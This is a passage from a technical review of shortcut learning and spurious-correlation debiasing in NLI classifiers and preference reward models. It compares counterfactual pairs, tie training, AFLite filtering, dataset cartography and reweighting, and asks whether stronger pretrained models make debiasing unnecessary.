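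The researchers took preference pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, keeping its rejected label. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and added 250 ordinary pairs for structure and jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and RewardBench scores barely changed.

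The averages hide large differences between features. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

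Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Training reduced skew for every feature, even though before training the models favored lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often. For those two features, training moved the models further from human judgment. RewardExplainer's pairs carry the same risk because they also put the unwanted feature only in rejected responses.

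The researchers also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Skew towards longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human figure of 33.7%, and skew towards jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9%. So one set of pairs can reduce several biases at once if those biases have already been identified.

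Bharadwaj and colleagues do not report a comparison with the same amount of ordinary extra data. This comparison matters because ordinary data produced most of the improvement on one of the two bias benchmarks in the RewardExplainer experiments. They also do not report whether training against one feature changed the others. GPT-4o followed the same rewriting instructions for the training and test pairs, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognize its rewrites.

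### Recombining responses across prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) divide the causes of a preference into how well a response answers its prompt and "context-free artifacts", which depend on the responses alone. They train their robust reward model (RRM) on new pairs that combine prompts and responses from different examples, without naming any feature.

For each example, they draw two others at random, which gives six responses to compare under the original prompt. One of the 15 possible pairs is the original. The other 14 get their labels from two rules:

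- If only one response was written for this prompt, it wins. This covers eight pairs.
- If neither was written for it, the pair is a tie. This covers six pairs.

Suppose chosen responses contain bold text more often than rejected ones. In the eight pairs with a winner, originally chosen and originally rejected responses each win as often as they lose. Bold text is then equally common among winners and losers, as is every other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. The original pairs still contain the artifact, but it predicts much less of the combined data.

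Recombining prompts and responses changes the preference labels. A response that lost under its own prompt is now preferred to an off-topic one, and a pair with a clear winner becomes a tie when both responses are matched with an unrelated prompt. This method resembles the remedy that Elazar and colleagues used for NLI, where adding unrelated sentence pairs trained a model to use the premise.

The reward model in this study reads both responses together and predicts which is better. The researchers first trained it on 700,000 ordinary pairs, then used it to filter a random half of the new pairs, keeping those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million pairs in total for training RRM. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

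| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| With recombined pairs | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

Accuracy rose by 14 points on Chat Hard and fell by 4 on Reasoning, which covers math and code. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in those subjects. The tie rule may also have contributed to the drop. Correct arithmetic is better than faulty arithmetic under almost any prompt, but the rule treats two off-topic solutions as equal even if one has a mistake. The filter makes this worse because it keeps the ties where the original model scored one response clearly higher.

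Policies trained using RRM also did better. The team sampled five responses per prompt, used each reward model to select the best and worst, and trained a policy on these pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 41.1% to 43.3%, and from 33.5% to 52.5% after a statistical adjustment for length. Average length fell from 2,416 characters to 1,723, and most of the 19-point adjusted gain depends on the length adjustment. Leaving out the ties made little difference, with an adjusted win rate of 51.7% and a slightly higher score on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

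RRM offers some evidence about biases that its training did not target, such as length: answers became shorter. The researchers also added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses before training. When RRM picked the best of several answers, it chose ones with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. But RRM was trained on more than three times as many examples as the baseline, and no model in the comparison was trained on 2.4 million ordinary pairs.

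### Training on ties

Another approach is to pair two equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature (one that should not affect the preference) and pick the winner at random. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call this tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*.

Suppose two responses are equally good, the preference label is chosen at random, and a reward model gives the longer response a 0.8 probability of winning. When the label marks the longer response as the loser, the loss pushes its lead in reward down with a strength of 0.8. When the label marks it as the winner, the loss pushes the lead up with a strength of 0.2. The average push is 0.3 downwards, and it reaches zero only when the probability is 0.5. Ties therefore don't push the probability below 0.5, whereas pairs in which the response favored by the bias always loses do.

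The theory treats a response's reward as a weighted sum of features and assumes that score differences are small. With one content feature and one spurious feature, the weight that training gives to the spurious feature is proportional to

v·m_s − c·m_c

Here m_s and m_c are the chosen response's average lead in the spurious feature and in content, v is the average squared lead in content, and c is the average product of the two leads. The first term is positive if, for example, chosen responses are longer on average. The second term reflects any tendency for length and content to vary together.

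The two terms can cancel. If people judge content alone and the model can measure content as well as they can, the model gives length no weight, even if better answers tend to be longer. But balancing the data so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length removes only the first term, so if c is positive, the model learns to penalize length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which cancels the average style difference in its training data, acknowledges that this does not remove the effect of correlation.

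Ties shrink the weight on the spurious feature whichever term caused it. If a fraction α of the training pairs are ordinary, the share of the weight that remains is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

where λ and σ² measure how much the spurious feature varies within ordinary pairs and within ties. With 30% ordinary pairs and equal variation, at most 30% of the weight remains. It never reaches exactly zero.

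Moya and colleagues tested this by training a language model with DPO to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and three other details only correlated with quality in the training data. With ordinary training, the model scored 92.3% on similar test data and 64.2% when the correlation was reversed. When trained with ties, it scored 92.4% and 86.7%. When the correlation was weakened instead, ties raised accuracy from 74.0% to 82.9%. Oddly, the model trained with ties did better under a reversed correlation than under a weakened one, though the test sets may differ in difficulty.

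The researchers used a small neural network to test whether adding ordinary data would work as well as adding ties. As they added ordinary pairs, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25%. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%. This agrees with the theory, in which more data from the same source gives a more precise estimate of the same faulty weights.

The method depends on someone recognizing a tie. Ties can't correct errors in the judgment used to make them, a point conceded in a reply in the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the paper. Ties also reduce the weight only on features that differ within a tied pair, so they leave a bias unchanged if it never varies within those pairs.

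Some ties are much more useful for training than others, because a tie changes nothing if the model already scores both responses equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore train a model on ordinary pairs first, then keep the ties where its two scores are furthest apart. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on hotels under a reversed correlation was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

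In a second task, a safe response was always preferred to an unsafe one, and the researchers inserted emojis so that the safe response usually had more. They made ties by removing the emojis from the safe response. When the unsafe response usually had more emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

These comparisons control for the number of ties, but they measure only the features that differ between the tied answers. Moya and colleagues also assume that ties are readily available, and do not explain how to make reliable ones from natural preference data. Deleting emojis from an answer rarely changes what it tells the reader, but shortening it often does.

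## Does removing easy examples from the training data help?

Deleting examples is simpler than editing them. If a model learns its shortcuts from the examples that are easiest for it, a developer could remove those and train normally on the rest. For NLI, this raised accuracy on several challenge sets, but training failed when too few easy examples were left. For preference data, studies disagree about whether the easy or the hard pairs are harmful.

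### Deleting what a simple classifier can predict

The most direct approach is to delete examples that contain a known giveaway. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the SNLI hypotheses for words and phrases that usually came with one label. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses with "video games" were contradictions. They deleted every training example with a phrase whose link to a label exceeded a threshold, then trained ESIM, a network from before BERT, on the rest. In the table, "easy" test examples contain only phrases that point to the right label, and "hard" ones contain only phrases that point to a wrong one. All figures in the table are percentages.

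| Deleted from the training data | Data kept | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| Phrases with one label over 80% of the time | 67.4 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 |
| The same number at random | 67.4 | 86.9 | 97.3 | 67.9 |
| Phrases with one label over 50% of the time | 4.0 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| The same number at random | 4.0 | 76.8 | 94.6 | 48.9 |

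Deleting a third of the data raised accuracy on hard examples by 2.7 points and lowered it on the full test set by 1.4. A stricter threshold for deletion left so little data that the model did worse on hard examples than with no deletion.

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, needs no list of giveaways. *WinoGrande* (2019), the paper behind a dataset of pronoun puzzles, introduced it, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. On SNLI, it works as follows:

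1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training set and set that tenth aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random 64 times. Each time, train a linear classifier on 50,000 embeddings and let it label the others.
3. Score each example by the share of these held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
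5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach that score or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

An example labeled correctly in 52 of the 58 times it was held out scores 0.90, so AFLite is likely to remove it. AFLite deleted the pair "The dog is catching a treat" and "The cat is not catching a treat", a contradiction containing "cat" and "not", two well-known giveaways for that label. But it also deleted the inference from a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand to "A man smiles", which is easy because it is plainly true.

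Le Bras and colleagues cut SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa on the remaining examples. The table shows accuracy in percent on the HANS examples where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| HANS rule | All of SNLI | Filtered third | Random third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4 | 94.1 | 56.6 |
| Subsequence | 28.2 | 46.3 | 19.6 |
| Constituent | 21.7 | 38.5 | 13.8 |

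The gains over a random third are large, but these figures leave out the entailed half of HANS, so part of the gain may come from answering "entailment" less often. On seven other tests of linguistic skill and robustness, filtering changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points compared with training on the full data. It helped more on Adversarial NLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool existing models. After further training on each of its three rounds, the model that started from filtered data was ahead by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points.

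The paper's best-known result is that RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. For this experiment, Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training data more strictly, down to 92,000 examples, and also filtered the test data, which made the questions harder. The drop therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by debiasing the training data alone. The accuracy of a hypothesis-only RoBERTa fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which suggests that filtering removed many artifacts. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

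A later comparison on WinoGrande better shows how much accuracy a model loses when easy examples are removed. RoBERTa scored 79.7% on the validation set after training on all the data, 76.8% after training on the third that AFLite kept, and 73.3% after training on a random third.

### Hard for whom?

AFLite removes examples that are easy to predict from one model's embeddings, but these may not be the examples that are easy for another model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested 18 pretrained models on data filtered with a modified AFLite. Filtering disproportionately hurt models with the same backbone as the filter, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. This is consistent with Le Bras and colleagues' own results, in which BERT trailed RoBERTa by 1.3 points on the original SNLI, 5.6 points on data filtered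 with RoBERTa and 9.6 points on data filtered with BERT. A developer who filters preference pairs with one backbone and trains a reward model on another may therefore leave in shortcuts that the reward model can learn.

The 2021 study also found that filtering disproportionately kept examples on which annotators disagreed. For example, AFLite kept a pair with the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", labeled "neutral", though many people would call it entailment. A filter that deletes predictable examples keeps the ones with doubtful labels, because no classifier can predict those reliably.

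### Easy, ambiguous and hard-to-learn examples

A method called dataset cartography separates doubtful examples from useful ones. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained RoBERTa on a whole dataset and recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label after every epoch. They then computed two numbers per example:

confidence = mean of these probabilities

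variability = standard deviation of these probabilities

If the probabilities over four epochs are 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, confidence is 0.6 and variability is 0.31. Plotting all examples on these two axes gives a map with three regions:

- Easy to learn: high confidence and low variability. Most examples are here.
- Ambiguous: high variability, because the model keeps changing its answer.
- Hard to learn: low confidence and low variability, because the model is wrong almost every time.

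The researchers trained new models on one third of the data at a time. The table shows percent accuracy on test data from the same source and, after the slash, accuracy on a separate and usually harder test set. In QNLI, a task derived from SQuAD, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Training data | SNLI / NLI Diagnostics | WinoGrande / Winograd Schema Challenge | QNLI / Adversarial SQuAD |
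|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 / 61.8 | 79.7 / 86.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| Random third | 91.3 / 60.4 | 73.3 / 85.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
| Highest-confidence third | – | 69.4 / 83.9 | – |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8 / 62.0 | 77.9 / 87.2 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 / 63.5 | 78.7 / 87.6 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

Models trained on the ambiguous third of the data outscored models trained on the full dataset by 1.6 to 2.2 points on every separate test set, and scored at most 1 point lower on the original task. They also did better on WinoGrande than models trained on the third that AFLite selected. The gains are modest, and the SNLI figures are the best of three runs. The method doesn't save computing time, because drawing the map requires training on all the data first.

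Ambiguous examples alone were not enough. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of WinoGrande, it stayed at chance level, even after restarts, although it could learn from random subsets of the same size. When they replaced a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones, the model learned and was more accurate on WinoGrande itself than one trained on a random 17%. Accuracy fell again when they included too many easy examples.

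The hard-to-learn region contained many labeling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the WinoGrande labels, retrained the model, and found that its confidence on those examples dropped. A simple classifier that learned to spot such drops flagged 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 examples as suspect. In a sample of 50 flagged examples, 76% were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of unflagged ones. This region is probably larger in preference data, where labels are noisier.

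### Changing the balance of the data

Filtering shrinks a dataset, but a developer can generate new examples to make up for the loss. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write NLI examples and used RoBERTa to discard those with doubtful labels. To find artifacts, they measured how far each feature's labels departed from an even three-way split:

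z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n)

Here n is the number of examples with the feature and p is the share of them with a given label. If a word occurs in 900 examples and half are contradictions, z is 10.6, far higher than chance would produce. The features included single words, two-word phrases, length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. The filter built a new dataset batch by batch, rejecting any example with a feature that was already too strongly associated with its label.

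This would have rejected about 85% of the generated SNLI examples, because GPT-2 had learned the artifacts too. The team therefore trained GPT-2 further to avoid them. The table compares BERT's accuracy on three training sets for MultiNLI.

| Training data | Examples | MultiNLI | MultiNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 383,000 | 84.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
| Original plus filtered new examples | 744,000 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
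| Filtered original plus filtered new examples | 744,000 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 67.7 |

Filtering the original examples as well raised scores on both challenge sets, but turned a 1-point gain on MultiNLI into a 0.7-point loss. Both debiased sets are nearly twice the size of the original, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. On the hard subset of SNLI, combining the new data with product of experts worked better than using either alone. BERT scored 80.3% with ordinary training, 82.8% with the new data, 82.9% with product of experts and 84.5% with both.

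Reweighting existing examples avoids generated text, but it worked less well. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) searched for example weights that would give every common word an even split of labels. In SNLI, the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples, so balancing that word alone would require each of the 13 to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. With 3,866 words to balance at once, the weights cut SNLI's average imbalance from 0.057 to 0.040. The weights worked better on QNLI and Quora Question Pairs, but made MultiNLI less balanced.

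The researchers then tested whether models were more accurate on examples where a word came with its usual label than on examples where it did not. RoBERTa still showed very strong evidence of this bias after training on reweighted SNLI, with p-values around 10⁻¹⁴ compared with 10⁻²³ or less before. The evidence disappeared only on QNLI, where it had been weak to begin with. Networks trained from scratch also stayed biased, so pretraining can't be the whole cause. A p-value depends on both sample size and the size of the bias, so these results show that bias remained but not how much.

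One likely reason is that balancing single words made longer phrases less balanced. In a sample of 200 two-word phrases from SNLI, the average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Another likely reason is that weighting examples more heavily doesn't add variety, so the data still contain only 13 ways for "nobody" to occur without a contradiction. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the data may not be enough, which fits a wider argument that perfect balance is neither possible nor desirable.

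### A few biased preference pairs are enough

Bold text and lists are easy to detect, so developers could delete the preference pairs that contain them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this after measuring how strongly existing judges favor such formatting. For each feature, they made 200 pairs of responses that differed only in formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of cases, and the reward model FsfairX did so in 95.5%. A version of FsfairX that other researchers had debiased against different cues preferred bold text in only 77.5% of cases, but it preferred lists in 84.0%, compared with 68.5% for the original FsfairX.

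To see how little data creates such a bias, the team removed every pair with bold text or lists from a public preference dataset. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of a response beat the plain one, and trained eight-billion-parameter reward models. The table shows how often, in percent, these models preferred the formatted version.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold | List |
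|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The largest of these additions was at most about 500 pairs. But the added pairs had an unusually strong effect because the two responses in each pair differed only in format and no other pairs contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, the two responses usually differ in more than format, so the same number of pairs would probably have a weaker effect. The counterfactual pairs that developers use to remove a bias are efficient for the same reason.

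Policies trained using the reward models picked up the bias. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt from a Llama 3 model, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on these with DPO. The policy then used more bold text and lists than before. The increase was largest when the reward model was trained on the added pairs, but it occurred even when the reward model was trained on no formatted responses. Methods that keep sampling from the policy as it changes, including PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, amplified the bias further.

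Deleting formatted pairs removed most of the reward model's bias, but it required discarding 57% of the pairs. The table compares deletion with a method that splits the reward into a quality score and a format score and penalizes any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. The last column gives the average across four RewardBench categories, excluding pairs in which only one response is formatted.

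| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 78.4 |
| Split reward | 50.5 | 53.0 | 85.7 |

Zhang and colleagues blame the 6-point loss on the smaller dataset. They did not test a random subset of the same size, so the loss may also have come from deleting better-than-average pairs. Splitting the reward removed about as much bias without the loss. For bold text, which appears in under 2% of responses, the team had to sort the pairs by whether they contained formatting, because a batch with hardly any bold text gives a meaningless correlation.

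### Are the easy or the hard preference pairs harmful?

Researchers have also filtered preference pairs by difficulty, mostly to train policies directly rather than reward models. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts cartography by scoring all the responses to each prompt. The mean score measures quality and the variance measures how much the responses differ in quality, so high variance marks an easy comparison. In the original maps, high variance marked an ambiguous example.

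The experiments used DPO and a variant called SimPO to train Llama 3 8B on parts of UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Random third | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| Responses of very different quality | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Similar responses, both weak | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Similar responses, both good | 17.7 | 25.2 |

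The easy comparisons did worst, but the gap between the last two rows is larger than the gap between easy comparisons and weak similar ones. The quality of the responses apparently mattered more than their similarity. The pattern also depended on the setup. With Mistral 7B and DPO, every subset scored about 7%, and on a dataset with human labels the differences were under one point.

Two other studies found that the hard pairs were the harmful ones. Gao and colleagues found that dropping the pairs that DPO models learned last raised policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16%. Presenting the remaining pairs from easy to hard brought no further benefit, and changing the learning rate did not fix training on the hard ones. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) split UltraFeedback by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained policies on 5,000 pairs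 from each part. The policies trained on the pairs with the widest gaps did best. The paper nevertheless argues against discarding narrow-gap pairs, because it considers them informative if training handles them differently.

The findings conflict partly because "easy" can mean two things: that one response is clearly better by some outside standard, or that the model in training already ranks the pair correctly. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two, and some pairs that a policy ranked correctly by a wide margin had strongly negative margins under an outside reward model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two measures by selecting pairs with a large outside margin that the policy does not yet reflect. This excludes pairs the model has already learned and many mislabeled ones,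 and they report better results than with either margin alone.

Recent work on reward models also looks for pairs of medium difficulty. *RightDiff* (2026) first uses 50,000 ordinary comparisons to train a reward model that writes out its judgments. For reinforcement learning, it then uses 5,000 comparisons that this model gets right in two to six of eight attempts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) makes hard pairs by taking the good response from a weaker language model and the bad one from a stronger model that has been given, for example, a slightly off-topic prompt.

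But two responses can be similar without making a useful training pair. RightDiff takes some of its training data from Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers removed comments that would give away the faulty program. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that the two programs in that dataset often differ only in whether they have inline comments. A filter that looks for difficult pairs could keep these, although they can teach a reward model only a preference about comments.

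A fixed filter may also go out of date during training. *DynaCF* (2026) treats a pair as risky only if the current reward model relies on surface cues to rank it. The method edits the style of the responses, measures how much the gap between their scores changes, and gives the pair less weight at that step if the change is large. It doesn't delete any pairs, so a pair can regain its weight later.

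The policy studies don't show which pairs teach shortcuts, because the judges that scored the policies also favor formatting. ArmoRM, the judge in Gao and colleagues' experiments on difficulty, preferred the version with bold text 98% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge also favors bold text, which appeared in 43% of the responses it preferred and 17% of those it rejected. Dropping easy pairs might still help reward models, which memorize clearly decided pairs the most, but a test of this would need a benchmark that controls for style, such as RM-Bench.

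## Do stronger pretrained models make debiasing unnecessary?

Researchers tested most NLI debiasing methods on BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters. Switching to a stronger pretrained model raised accuracy on HANS more than debiasing did, and also raised accuracy on MultiNLI. But the stronger models failed when researchers removed the training examples that contradict the shortcut.

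### A better backbone against a better loss

Liu and colleagues, who cross-tested corrections for three biases on BERT, also trained other models on MultiNLI without debiasing. The table gives accuracy in percent. ESIM predates BERT. The last row shows the best result any single correction achieved on each test.

| Model | HANS | SNLI hard | Surface patterns | Antonyms | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
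| ESIM | 49.8 | 55.1 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 77.3 |
| BERT-base | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 85.6 | 83.5 |
| BERT-large | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 72.0 | 76.6 | 80.9 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.0 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 92.4 | 89.9 |
| BERT-base, best correction for each test | 71.0 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 87.8 | 84.3 |

RoBERTa-large scored 16.2 points higher than BERT-base on HANS, while the best single correction added 7.2 points. No correction helped on every test, but both RoBERTa models beat BERT-base on all of them.

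Larger models and more pretraining text both seem to help. BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base and scored 6.6 points higher on HANS. RoBERTa-large has the same architecture as BERT-large but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, and scored another 9.6 points higher.

RoBERTa-large made 45% fewer errors than BERT-base on HANS and 39% fewer on MultiNLI, so the improvement was not specific to the shortcut. The absolute gain was larger on HANS mainly because BERT-base made more errors there.

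### Learning from rare exceptions

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models learn more from the few MultiNLI examples that break the overlap rule. Another possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model enough grammar not to rely on the rule.

The team counted 727 non-entailed training examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably because they matched words differently. The team then sorted all non-entailed examples by word overlap and deleted them, starting with those that had the most overlap. As a control, they deleted the same number of examples at random.

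Deleting the high-overlap examples lowered HANS accuracy for every model, while random deletion left it unchanged. With 6.4% of the training data deleted, most pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large scored slightly higher than the others. Since 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 examples, pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably helped HANS accuracy too.

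The results for the three HANS rules fit this account. About 85% of the 727 exceptions contradict only the general lexical-overlap rule. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, compared with 63.9% on the subsequence part and 70.0% on the constituent part.

Models also need more training to learn from exceptions. BERT-base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three epochs, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when in-distribution accuracy levels off will therefore stop too early. Differences in training may also explain why scores for the same backbone vary so much between studies. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored only 52.4% on HANS with ordinary training and 63.8% with product of experts. The second score is about what Liu and colleagues' BERT achieved without debiasing.

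Choosing how long to train is harder for reward models. Developers have usually trained them for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, and some exceptions in preference data are labeling errors that a model should not learn. *RewardBench 2* found that a second epoch sometimes helped. The extra epoch raised one model's average score from 60.0% to 63.5%, but at a higher learning rate it lowered the score from 55.6% to 52.9%.

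### Exceptions that are hard to learn from

Stronger pretrained models brought much smaller gains on PAWS, the challenge set for Quora Question Pairs. The table shows Tu and colleagues' results in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
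| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

The Quora training data do contain 247 exceptions, pairs that use exactly the same words but are not duplicates. These are harder to learn from, however. One PAWS pair consists of the question "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and a version with "poor" and "rich" swapped. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each challenge set, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples.

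Training on related datasets at the same time raised PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9% for BERT-base and from 42.6% to 51.7% for RoBERTa-base. Removing 228 exceptions from the Quora data erased most of BERT-base's gain, cutting its accuracy to 38.2%. Removing exceptions from the added MultiNLI data made little difference. The extra data apparently helped the model use the Quora exceptions but could not replace them.

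### When the data contain no exceptions

If two rules give the same answer on every training example, they have the same training loss, and the model will tend to follow whichever rule is easier to learn from its pretrained starting point. A stronger pretrained model may make the intended rule easier to learn, but it contains no information about which rule the developers intended.

The shorter response wins in roughly 40% of preference pairs, so a strong pretrained model has plenty of counterexamples to length bias to learn from, provided that those labels reflect quality. Counterexamples to formatting bias can be much scarcer. Zhang and colleagues' reward models learned a strong bias towards bold text and lists from a few hundred pairs that favored them, with no pairs favoring the opposite, although the models had over 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base.

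*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared Llama models of three sizes after training them on data with a weak (10%) or strong (90%) spurious correlation. On one instruction-following task with DPO, the 70-billion-parameter model beat the 3-billion-parameter one by 5.0 points (42.4% to 37.4%) under the weak correlation and by 2.4 points under the strong one. With two other training methods, the smallest model did best under the strong correlation. These differences are small and inconsistent, and they provide no evidence that larger models are more robust when few training examples go against the correlation.

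### Which shortcuts remain in language models

Large language models usually do NLI from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MultiNLI, so they have less opportunity to learn that dataset's artifacts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and seven other models on HANS and on altered MultiNLI examples. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. The HANS rows cover only non-entailed examples.

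| Test | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HANS, subsequence | 73.5 | 61.3 |
| HANS, constituent | 80.0 | 94.0 |
| Irrelevant negation added | 54.3 | 58.3 |
| Irrelevant repetition added | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| Premise in biblical style | 70.0 | 69.3 |

GPT-4 no longer relied on the simple overlap rule that had made BERT-era models do so badly. Its score fell most when a phrase such as "and green is not red" was added to the hypothesis. Some of that drop probably comes from the oddness of the text rather than the old link between negation and contradiction, because adding "red is red" five times, which contains no negation, also lowered its score by 18 points.

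Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models use shortcuts more, but this depends heavily on the prompt. With three worked examples, Llama 2 70B got only 3.6% of the non-entailed overlap examples right, compared with 75.3% for the 7B version. The 70B model also got every entailed example right, so it was answering "entailment" almost every time. Without worked examples, the two sizes scored about the same, 40.7% and 40.0%.

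Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the opposite trend in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without chat training. Accuracy on HANS and MultiNLI was poor without worked examples but improved with even one, and larger models did better. The researchers read 40 of the MultiNLI errors made by the largest model (405 billion parameters) and found some ambiguity in every one, so MultiNLI accuracy for such a model partly measures agreement with doubtful labels.

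Small models can still fail on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy for Gemma 3 1B, close to chance. Fine-tuning on little data also leaves room for improvement. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that adding a general principle for the task to the training signal raised the HANS accuracy of Llama and Qwen models trained on a small part of MultiNLI. The gains were mostly on non-entailed examples.

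### Cues that current models can still use

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models by deleting words that a person would need. They measured how much of a model's lead over chance survived:

retained share = (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on original text − chance)

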